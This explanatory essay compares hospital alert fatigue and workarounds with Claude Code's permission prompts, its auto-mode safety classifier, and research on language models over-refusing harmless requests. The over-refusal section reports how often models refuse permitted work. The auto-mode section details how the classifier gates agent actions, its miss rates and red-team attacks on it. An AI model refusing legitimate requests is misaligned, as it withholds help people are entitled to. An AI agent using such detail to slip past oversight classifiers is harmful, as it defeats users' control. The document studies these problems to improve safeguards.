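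Removing an alert is slow. A team meets monthly to review alerts with very low acceptance rates, usually 1% or less. It takes some of them back to the committees that approved them, which are often reluctant to remove them. The hospital has thousands of alerts and retires at most two a month. At two a month, removing just 2,000 alerts would take more than 80 years, even if no new ones were added.

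The interviews cover one hospital, and more than 400 invitees did not reply, so the results can't show how common this arrangement is. But they explain how an organisation can know it has too many alerts and still keep nearly all of them.

### What happens when hospitals remove alerts

The best test so far took place in nine Dutch intensive care units. Medical Xpress' *Study shows a computerized decision support system reduces high-risk drug combinations* (2024) describes how a national panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists decided which drug combinations were dangerous enough to warrant an alert in units where staff already watch patients closely. The researchers turned off alerts for the other combinations. Each unit switched to the selective system at a different time, in random order, so the researchers could compare units that had switched with those that had not.

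The trial included 9,887 patients. After adjustment for differences between units and between patients, the selective system reduced the high-risk drug combinations patients received by 12% (margin of error 5% to 18%). Staff also monitored the remaining high-risk combinations better, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

Removing useless alerts may not explain the whole improvement, because only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before the trial. In the other four, the selective system was compared with no alerts, so some of the benefit may have come from having any warning at all. The trial still shows that a short list of alerts can change what doctors do, which most long lists have not done.

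Takizawa and colleagues studied a hospital that removed two kinds of alert, which together appeared about 13,000 times a month. One flagged prescriptions for a "powerful drug". The other flagged prescriptions containing seven or more drugs, which would reduce the hospital's reimbursement. They compared prescriptions over the 12 months before and after the change.

Prescriptions for powerful drugs did not jump, and their share then declined slightly. The alert for those drugs had interrupted doctors about 10,500 times a month and apparently done nothing to restrain their prescribing. The share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, which suggests the other alert had worked a little. The hospital saw no resulting harm to patients. The study had no comparison hospital, though, and it did not measure whether doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully.

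Hospitals can also make an alert harder to get past. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, while reminders stopped 1%.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Programmers now face a similar stream of prompts from AI agents. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. A bad command can delete a database or publish a secret key, so Claude Code originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file.

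Claude Code users approved 93% of approval prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they were willing to disagree with it, at least about what it should build.

Many users had also found ways to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permissions. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically. Some were far broader than they looked. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Among active users, 43% had a rule of this sort, and another 5% had allowed every command.

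These workarounds are at least as informative as the approval rate. If 5 of every 1,000 prompts concerned a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of the prompts. An approval rate of 97% could therefore come from users who had stopped reading or from users who read everything and found most commands safe.

### The planted commands

To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

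Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to a safety classifier, a separate AI model that can block actions. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands (about 5%) that the classifier had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone, so inattentive human review added little protection.

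The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's performance did not change. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although people who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers to begin with. Fatigue can't account for the whole problem, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

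The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic was testing a product it sells, and the result favoured that product. The testers worked in a specially built environment with none of their own code at risk, and a programmer who could lose a real database may read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful. The 13.6% is probably a poor estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands in real work, but it is strong evidence that showing a prompt does not ensure that anyone has reviewed the command.

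### How auto mode works

Anthropic's replacement, called auto mode, asks the classifier for permission instead of the user. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go straight through, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. The classifier checks most other actions in two stages:

1. A quick check answers yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
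2. If the quick check blocks the action, the classifier looks at the same information again and reasons through it before making a final decision.

At both stages the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to approve something dangerous.

The second stage exists to reduce false positives. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also allowed some actions that the first had correctly blocked. In 52 real cases where an agent had tried to do something dangerous, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, or from about three cases to about nine.

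This change would fail a check that counted only missed dangers. Anthropic accepted it because every false positive interrupts the work. A blocked agent first looks for a safer way to do the job, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. At a false positive rate of 8.5%, false positives alone would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. A more cautious classifier would therefore soon return users to the approval prompts they had stopped reading.

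The 17% is a rough estimate, since 9 cases out of 52 are compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any dangers nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, asking an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes does not necessarily give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

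Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that devised attacks against it. The share of these attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were artificial, so the 17% on real cases may not have fallen by a similar amount.

### Auto mode in ordinary use

Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These results from real work support the tester study, but they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide, because users chose their own mode and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions,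 so they don't measure the risk in an average session.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of how three customers use the feature, reports that the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the blocks could equally well be false alarms. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions will include a block, even if no agent attempts anything dangerous. As with a doctor's override, somebody has to check whether a block was right before it can count as evidence of protection.

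Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. According to the company, a classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a large improvement for someone who had been bypassing permissions, but may be a step backwards for someone who actually read every prompt. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. One Gusto engineer uses auto mode for routine work but checks each action by hand when a session touches the company's production infrastructure.

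## Hospital checks that block urgent treatment

Doctors who have stopped reading drug alerts can click past them. Hospitals can prevent this with a hard stop, a block that the user cannot dismiss, but it also stops a doctor who has read the warning and has a good reason to go ahead. The patient may be getting worse in the meantime.

### A trial that an ethics board stopped

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (TMP/sulfa) are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept prescribing the combination.

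*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial that began in August 2006 and tested a stronger control. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals either to keep getting the phone calls or to get a pop-up that blocked the second drug. Clinicians could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that they were giving the antibiotic to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second option only seven times. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because an override was possible but deliberately inconvenient.

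The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not order the blocked drug again within ten minutes. The success rate was 57% for the 194 alerts in the pop-up group, compared with 13.5% for the 148 occasions in the other group when the alert would have appeared. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

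The researchers also checked every month for patients whose treatment the pop-up had disrupted, and found four in total. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The university's ethics board considered these cases serious enough to end the trial early, after about six months. The board had initially been so sure the pop-up would work that it questioned whether leaving half the clinicians with phone calls instead was ethical.

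The pop-up's wording may have contributed to the delays. It included an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic but none for patients who urgently needed warfarin. Clinicians prescribing warfarin saw only an instruction to discontinue the antibiotic first.

### Why success did not settle the question of safety

The ten-minute measure doesn't show whether a clinician dropped a dangerous order or gave up on a necessary one, so each of the four delays could have counted as a success. The measure also leaves out bleeding, the reason for having a control.

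The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients. If patients followed the same proportions as alerts, the pop-up kept about 23 more of them from taking both drugs than phone calls would have, and delayed treatment for four. By this rough estimate, it did more good than harm only if the average delay was less than about six times as harmful as the average case of taking both drugs.

The trial could not show whether that was so. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays might have caused, but four patients are too few to be reassuring. Even if half of all such delays caused harm, a group of four would escape unharmed about one time in 16. As for harm from the drug interaction, Strom and Schinnar say that someone would have to review the records of the patients who received both drugs. The board's decision was defensible, since it had evidence of delays and none of prevented bleeding,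 but it doesn't prove that the pop-up did more harm than good.

A hard stop does the least damage when almost nobody it blocks has a legitimate reason to continue. Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*. Strom's example was a prescription of isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman, an order that is hard to justify. But some patients, including some with HIV, have good reason to take warfarin and TMP/sulfa together, and about 300 patients a year were still receiving both after the trial, according to Penn Medicine.

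### Barcode checks at the bedside

Many hospitals also check drugs when a nurse gives them. The nurse scans a barcode on the drug and another on the patient's wristband, and software compares both with the doctor's order and shows an alarm if something doesn't match. The nurse can then correct the mistake or override the alarm and enter a reason. The nurse can also override the check if a barcode won't scan.

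In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied barcode checks at five US hospitals by watching nurses, interviewing staff, attending meetings and analysing logs. They catalogued 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses skipped a step, such as scanning the patient's wristband, or recorded a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it. Others added steps, such as scanning one tablet's packet twice instead of scanning two packets, which hides the error if the second tablet is a different strength.

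The researchers also listed 31 causes, most of which had little to do with carelessness. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, and batteries died. Some barcodes wouldn't scan because somebody had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan them. Some computer carts didn't fit through the doors of patients' rooms, so the alarm went off in the corridor while the nurse was at the bedside.

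In December 2005, nurses at four of the hospitals overrode the check for 10.3% of the drugs they gave and 4.2% of the patient identifications. The reasons they entered suggest that they often could not scan the patient's wristband. Of the 6,035 patient overrides that the researchers could classify, about 60% involved a missing or unreadable wristband barcode, and another 22% involved dead batteries or other faulty equipment. The drug overrides are harder to interpret, because in 77% of them the nurse reported only that the scan had failed.

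### How a copied barcode falsifies the record

Unlike overrides, some workarounds leave no trace in the log. For example, a nurse might keep a spare copy of a patient's wristband barcode.

1. At the medicine cart, the nurse scans a drug ordered for that patient.
2. The nurse scans the spare barcode instead of the wristband.
3. The software finds that both codes match the order, and it logs the right drug for the right patient.
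4. The nurse walks into the room and, after an interruption, gives the drug to the patient in bed 5.

The software has compared the drug with a piece of paper that was always going to match it, so no alarm appears and the log is identical to one from a proper check. The record no longer reflects what happened, as was the case at the bank whose staff logged in as a dead colleague.

Koppel and colleagues found copied barcodes on doorjambs, clipboards, supply cupboards and the scanners themselves. Some nurses carried them on belt rings or wore several patients' codes on a sleeve. Scans of these copies would not appear among the overrides. A hospital that presses nurses to reduce overrides without repairing the wristbands and batteries could therefore record fewer overrides while its checks became less reliable.

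Barcode checks are still worth repairing rather than abandoning. Over one year at the same four hospitals, 23,828 alarms, or nearly four for every 1,000 scans, apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient instead of overriding the alarm. Not all of those mistakes would have hurt anyone, and the researchers didn't measure how many errors the workarounds caused, so nobody can calculate the net benefit from their data.

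Who should fix a check that blocks treatment depends partly on how people define user error. A report from the National Academies Press quotes a seller of health record software who told a US committee in 2011 that user error means acting inconsistently with the software's documentation. By that definition, nurses are at fault for every workaround in the catalogue, even those that began with a dead battery. The committee rejected this view because it leaves the vendor with nothing to fix. It held that the safety of software depends on how it behaves in actual clinical use, not on the software alone.

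*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review, reports that barcodes improve accuracy and consistency, but that poor fit with clinical work, interruptions and incomplete documentation can easily undermine those benefits. The barriers it lists include drugs and wristbands without working barcodes. Debono and colleagues observed Australian nurses who sometimes memorised patients' identification details or relied on bed numbers. Some gave drugs from a printed copy of the electronic record and signed for them in the system before or afterwards.

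### Logging in and being logged out

Automatic log-outs are a safeguard for when a doctor leaves a computer open at one patient's record, because the next doctor may order drugs for the wrong person without noticing. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith and colleagues, 2015) cites documented cases of this error. It also describes how clinicians get around the log-outs. At one hospital, staff put Styrofoam cups over the sensors that detected when somebody had walked away. At another, the most junior member of a medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard.

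A clinic's dictation system logged users out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. A physician who complained about this estimated that it used up almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day.

Another hospital had no automatic log-out but blocked staff from logging in while they were still logged in elsewhere. Nurses who had already put on sterile gowns for surgery sometimes found they had left a session open on a cart. They then had to take off the gown or shout for a colleague outside to stop work and log them out.

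A safety rule can also be dangerous when it requires an action instead of forbidding one. To make sure that nobody went without blood thinners, one records system kept clinicians from ending a session until they had ordered the drugs for every patient who met the criteria, even patients already taking them. To get out, clinicians had to order a second dose for those patients, quit, log in again and cancel the order. The researchers warn that the second dose could kill a patient who received it.

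Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, and also drew on reports from discussion lists and earlier research. They conclude that workarounds to computer security are the norm in healthcare. Their examples make that believable, but they did not count how often each practice occurs. They also describe a hospital technician who used a physician's PIN to create fake patient reports, which is the kind of harm that security rules are meant to prevent.

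### Did computerised ordering kill children in Pittsburgh?

In October 2002, Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh began requiring doctors to enter all orders in a commercial computer system. The system was meant to prevent mistakes, and it seemed to work. The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) reports that an earlier study at the hospital had found a significant improvement in adverse drug events.

*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) looked at deaths instead, among 1,942 children who had come from other hospitals for specialised care. The researchers expected to find that the system had saved lives. Before the change, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80%). In the five months afterwards, 36 of 548 died (6.57%); at the old rate, about 15 would have died. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that the odds of death had more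 than tripled, with a margin of error from about two to five and a half times the earlier odds.

The proposed explanation is delay. Staff could not enter orders for a child who was still on the way, because the child was not yet registered. Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, said in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that writing an order by hand took seconds, while the computer might require 10 to 20 clicks for a child entering intensive care. A nurse then had to activate the order, and a pharmacist had to process it. While the pharmacist was working on it, the doctor could not add another, even if the child had reacted badly to the first drug. Nurses could previously get drugs straight from a dispensing machine near the bedside, but now every order had to go through the system.

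Each of these steps could catch a mistake, but together they could dangerously delay treatment for a child who needs several drugs within minutes.

The evidence that the delays raised the death rate is circumstantial. Gesteland, Nebeker and Gardner (2006), in *These Are the Technologies That Try Men's Souls*, pointed out that Han and colleagues had never measured the delays, and that other changes at the hospital could have affected the death rate. Han and colleagues also said that their design could not establish cause and effect. They did rule out one simple alternative, that more children die in winter, because the association remained when they compared matching five-month periods.

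A Seattle hospital then installed the same system, and *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) found no increase in deaths in its children's intensive care unit. In 2010, *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality*, an announcement by Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford, reported a 20% fall in the hospital-wide death rate after the hospital introduced computerised ordering.

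| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Children transferred from other hospitals | All children in intensive care | Patients across the whole children's hospital |
| Period after the change | 5 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Change in death rate | 2.80% to 6.57% | 4.22% to 3.46%, not statistically significant | Down 20% after adjustment |
| Preparation | Installed in six days, without customisation | Lessons from Pittsburgh, ready-made sets of orders, emergency access to drugs | Lessons from earlier children's hospitals |

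Differences between the patients don't fully explain the different results. The Seattle study reported separately on 284 children who had come from other hospitals, the group most like Pittsburgh's. Their death rate fell from 9.6% to 6.29%. There were too few children to show that the system saved lives, but the result is evidence against an increase in deaths as large as Pittsburgh's. If the odds of death had risen as much as they did there, about a quarter of the transferred children would have died after the change.

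Preparation is a more likely explanation. PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (2011), a summary from a US government patient safety site, says leaders from the two hospitals met before Seattle's launch to work out what had gone wrong. Seattle then adopted standard sets of orders that doctors could enter quickly, encouraged doctors and nurses to talk face to face, and kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency. Because Seattle took these measures together, nobody can tell which mattered most.

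Stanford's result is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. The hospital acknowledged that other improvements in care may have contributed, and the margin of error ran from about 1% to 40%. But Stanford, unlike Pittsburgh, measured speed. Merrill, in *Study correlates CPOE with decreased mortality rates*, quotes the lead researcher saying that the time from ordering an urgent drug to giving it had improved by 20%. So computerised ordering does not have to slow urgent treatment.

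Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, collected comments from seven experts, who considered the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies "almost non-comparable" because their designs and installations differed so much. This is a good reason not to average the two results, and it also means that Seattle's success does not refute Pittsburgh's finding. The same software could have been dangerous in one hospital and harmless in another, and certifying the software alone would not have revealed the difference.

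### Breaking the glass

Seattle's emergency route to drugs is one version of a common compromise. For patient records, hospitals call it "break-glass" access, after the pane people smash to reach a fire alarm. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a 2026 proposal for a card that patients carry, describes how it usually works. In a true emergency, a clinician can override the normal access rules but must give a reason. The system logs the access automatically, and somebody reviews it later. The card would offer such an override for unconscious patients, who can't consent.

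Letting clinicians override a block and reviewing the override later moves most of the burden to after the treatment. The clinician loses a few seconds, and a reviewer who is under no time pressure decides whether the access was justified. This suits information and drugs that a patient may need at once, but it protects privacy less well than a strict block, because the review happens after someone has read the information. It works only if overrides are rare enough for people to review.

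*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital records system and found that staff used exceptions to the access controls too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites figures from Norway, where 12,298 health workers, about 45% of the users, had authorised their own access to roughly half of 100,000 patient records.

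At one override per record, that makes about 50,000 cases. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Nearly all the cases would probably be harmless, so the reviewer could easily become as inattentive as a doctor facing a stream of drug alerts.

Staff can have good reasons to override access rules frequently. Koppel, Smith and colleagues note that trainee doctors in the US change departments every 30 days, and that colleagues may consult them about a former patient whose record they can no longer open. If half the records need an exception, the ordinary rules probably don't describe who needs access. But when legitimate overrides are so common, somebody can easily look up a neighbour or a celebrity without attracting attention.

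The evidence of misuse is clearer for drug cabinets, locked machines that dispense medicines on the ward. A nurse can normally take out a drug only after a pharmacist has checked the order, but an override allows immediate access. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a 2025 review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent overrides in non-urgent cases, which put patients at risk by skipping the pharmacist's check. The reasons included queues at the cabinet, confusion about when overrides were allowed, and doctors who were late in writing prescriptions.

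Some of these causes can be fixed directly, for example by writing prescriptions on time. The review also describes a proposal to tie each override to a specific medical reason, so that administrators could see why nurses were bypassing the check and fix the underlying problem. Penn's pop-up shows the risk of accepting too few reasons. Its quick override covered only one medical reason, and anyone with a different reason had to phone the pharmacy. A list of accepted reasons therefore needs an option for unanticipated emergencies, with a person reviewing its use afterwards.

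## Why language models refuse harmless requests, and how this is measured

When an AI chatbot refuses a harmless request, researchers call the error a false refusal, or over-refusal. The user usually has nobody to contact about it, whereas a clinician blocked by Penn's pop-up could phone the pharmacy and explain. The hospital's programmers wrote the rule that caused their blocks, but a chatbot learns to refuse from examples, usually without its developers having written a rule against the request.

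### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters determine how likely each token is to come next. Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, adjusting the parameters to make each refusal more likely. But the same parameters produce the answers to every other request, so each adjustment changes those answers too.

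Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use a formula for the size of this side effect. Let $J(x)$ list how sensitive the model's output for a prompt $x$ is to each parameter. When the model trains on a refusal of $x$, the chance that it also refuses another prompt $x'$ rises roughly in proportion to

$$K(x',x) = J(x')\,J(x)^{\top}$$

$K$ is large when the model's responses to the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way. Suppose a model has two parameters, and its tendency to refuse has sensitivities to them of (3, 1) for a question about killing a person, (2, 1) for one about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program), and (0, 1) for one about hurricanes. A training step that raises the tendency to refuse the first question by 10 units also raises it by 7 for the Python question and by 1 for the hurricane question.

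Lu and colleagues estimated $K$ for real models, using 25 prompts of each kind. $K$ was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, and safety training barely changed it. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even an ordinary request, to describe how a hurricane forms, reached about 10% during training. The analysis covers only the first token of the answer, though earlier research suggests that this token largely determines whether a model refuses.

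If similarity between a model's internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes causes false refusals, reducing that similarity before safety training should prevent some of them. The researchers added a stage called contrastive refinement to do this, then gave models with and without it the same safety training.

| Model | Harmless look-alikes answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Preference for the refined model's answers |
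|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 83% | 72% → 81% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% → 71% | 95% → 94% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% → 85% | 93% → 91% | 46% |

The harmless prompts come from a benchmark that the researchers did not use in training. The results support their explanation, but on the two larger models, an AI judge slightly preferred the answers of the version without the extra stage. An older method that adjusts a model's internal activity led to a few more answers to the harmless prompts on two of the three models, but also to more unsafe responses to harmful ones.

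### Stock refusal sentences

The wording of the refusals in the training data matters too. Most of them open with a stock apology and then explain why the request is dangerous. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained copies of several models on the same 256 harmful requests, along with 1,024 ordinary ones, and changed only the form of the refusals. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

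| Form of the refusals in training | Harmless look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then explanation | 55% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 80% | 5% |

Starting refusals with "Thank you for asking!" did almost as much damage as starting them with an apology, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. So repetition is part of the problem. If every refusal in the training data begins with the same words, a model can learn to produce those words whenever a term such as "kill" appears, whatever the rest of the request means.

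Kim and Kim tested this by attaching the stock sentence only to training requests that contained one particular word. They trained five models this way, one each for "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". Each answered fewer harmless questions containing its own word than a model trained on explanations alone. For "shoot", the share answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the four models trained on other words stayed at 88% or above. The evidence is weaker for "kill", where the drop was three questions out of 50, and for "money", where all five models did worse.

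Training on explanations alone made the models slightly more likely to answer plain harmful requests. The rise from 2% to 6% in the table means four more harmful answers on a set of 100 requests. On four tests that use disguised or adversarial requests, the average rate of harmful answers did not rise.

### A perfect score for refusing everything

If a safety test contains only harmful requests and scores a model by the share it refuses, a model that refuses every request, harmless ones included, scores 100%. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made this point in *XSTest*, which introduced a test with both harmful and harmless requests.

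XSTest contains 250 harmless questions that use alarming words or touch on sensitive topics, such as how to kill a Python process or build a weapon in Minecraft. It also contains 200 harmful counterparts that change as little of the wording as possible, for example by replacing the Python process with a person. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will treat both questions the same way and get one of them wrong.

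The researchers read the answers themselves and sorted them into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Llama 2, run with the original safety instructions from its developer, Meta, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. For example, it refused to say where to buy a can of coke. A model from the French company Mistral, run without safety instructions, fully refused fewer than 1% of the harmless questions but only 23.5% of the harmful ones. GPT-4 did best, fully refusing 6.4% of the harmless questions and 97.5% of the harmful ones. Meta later removed its instructions, partly in response to an early version of this study.

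### Larger and harder tests

Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions. To find harder ones in bulk, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the writing:

1. Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, including violence and privacy.
2. After the researchers removed duplicates, Mixtral rewrote each prompt as five harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal.
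3. Three other models judged the results, and a prompt stayed in if at least two of them considered it safe.

This produced 80,000 prompts, including one that asks for legitimate ways to keep assets from being discovered. The researchers selected about 1,000 hard prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, and added 600 harmful prompts as a check. They searched answers to the full set for typical refusal phrases and had GPT-4 judge the answers to the hard and harmful prompts.

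Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard prompts and its successor Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%, compared with 7% for GPT-4o and 3% for Llama-3.1-70B. Some of the improvement over time reduced safety. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57% of the hard prompts. A later version refused 13% of them, but only 62% of the harmful prompts.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Health-ORSC-Bench*, applied a similar method to health. They collected 2,306 harmful prompts from existing tests and had a model rewrite them into nearly 40,000 supposedly harmless ones. They kept the 31,920 that at least four of seven moderation models classed as not harmful. The hard set consists of about 1,000 prompts that at least 10 of the 30 tested models refused.

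GPT-5 refused 67% of this hard set, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each about 50%, and Gemini 3 Pro 47%. Alibaba's Qwen-Max refused only 0.1%, but it also refused fewer harmful prompts than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Newer models have since replaced many of these. The percentages are a poor guide to how often models refuse ordinary health questions, because the hard set contains only prompts that many models had already refused.

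Zhang and colleagues also had another AI model, Grok-4, judge whether the answers were useful. Meditron-7B, a medical model, refused only 7% of the hard prompts, far less often than GPT-5. But it gave useful answers to fewer than 10% of them, compared with about 70% for Qwen-Max. Counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of Meditron's failures.

### Does safety require false refusals?

Cui and colleagues found that models that refused a larger share of harmful prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between the two rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This suggests that developers made their models safer mostly by making them refuse more prompts of both kinds.

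A later audit, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), appears to contradict this. It collected more than seven million answers to four sets of test prompts from 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If safety required false refusals, models with fewer false refusals should have given more harmful answers. The correlation between the two rates was −0.03, which is practically none.

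That number depends heavily on one model. Airavata, built for Hindi users, refused 41% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 12% of the harmful ones. Without Airavata, the correlation in the audit's OR-Bench results is about −0.4, a modest trade-off. The 0.89 may be too high if some of OR-Bench's hard "harmless" prompts are harmful, because careful models will rightly refuse them and appear overcautious.

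Individual models provide clearer evidence than either correlation. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the harmful ones. Llama-3-8B, a model of similar size, refused 11% of the harmless prompts but was no safer on the harmful ones, giving harmful answers to 0.3%. So at least some false refusals did not improve safety measurably on this test. Airavata shows that a model can also refuse many prompts and still be unsafe.

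Models wrongly refused harmless prompts about some groups more often than others. In a set of prompts about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of the harmless prompts mentioning Jewish people and 12% of those mentioning Latinos. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Meanwhile, Airavata gave harmful answers to 9% of the hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any model.

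### Worse answers in other languages

A model can answer a question and still leave out something useful because of its safety training. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), Yoon, Park and Ritter tested for this by comparing answers from safety-trained models with answers from versions whose tendency to refuse had been largely removed. They translated harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and asked an AI judge which answer was more helpful.

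The "safety cost" is the share of comparisons that the version without refusals wins. In a check covering three models and four languages, it was 32% in English, 36% in Chinese, 41% in Thai and 44% in Korean. If the two versions were equally good, the figure would be about 50%, so even in Korean the safety-trained models won more often than they lost. Removing the refusals may have slightly damaged the comparison versions, so the figures are better evidence of a gap between languages than of a net loss from safety training.

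Extra refusals explained most of the gap on OR-Bench's hard prompts but little of it on XSTest and the ordinary OR-Bench prompts, where there were often hardly any. When both versions answered, the judge's most common reason for preferring one was that it gave more usable steps and examples or covered more of the question.

The judge's choices were reasonably reliable. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese each reviewed about 100 comparisons, and when neither they nor the judge called a tie, they chose the same winner as the judge 88% to 93% of the time.

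Qwen3-32B was an exception, with a higher loss in English (57%) than in the other languages. Yoon and colleagues reproduced this by training two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model, one with 20,000 English safety examples and one with ordinary examples. The loss was 58% in English and averaged 42% in four other languages. They conclude that the safety training had barely taken effect outside English, which limited the damage to answers in other languages but also left those users less protected.

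### Who decides that a request is harmless?

A refusal is false only if the request was harmless, and on the large benchmarks AI models judge which requests are harmless. Cui and colleagues considered using Claude 3 Opus as a judge but rejected it because it was too conservative and agreed less with the other judges. When tested, it was among the models with the most false refusals. If it had been a judge, some of the prompts it was marked down for refusing might have been left out of the test.

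The judges' mistakes can also accumulate in the hard set. In a check against human experts, OR-Bench's three judges passed 16% of harmful prompts as safe. The researchers calculate that if a tenth of the candidates were harmful, about 1.8% of the prompts that passed would be harmful too, though they believe the real share is lower. At 1.8%, 80,000 prompts would include about 1,450 harmful ones, more than the entire hard set. Because careful models refuse harmful prompts, choosing the hard set by refusals could fill a good part of it with these mistakes.

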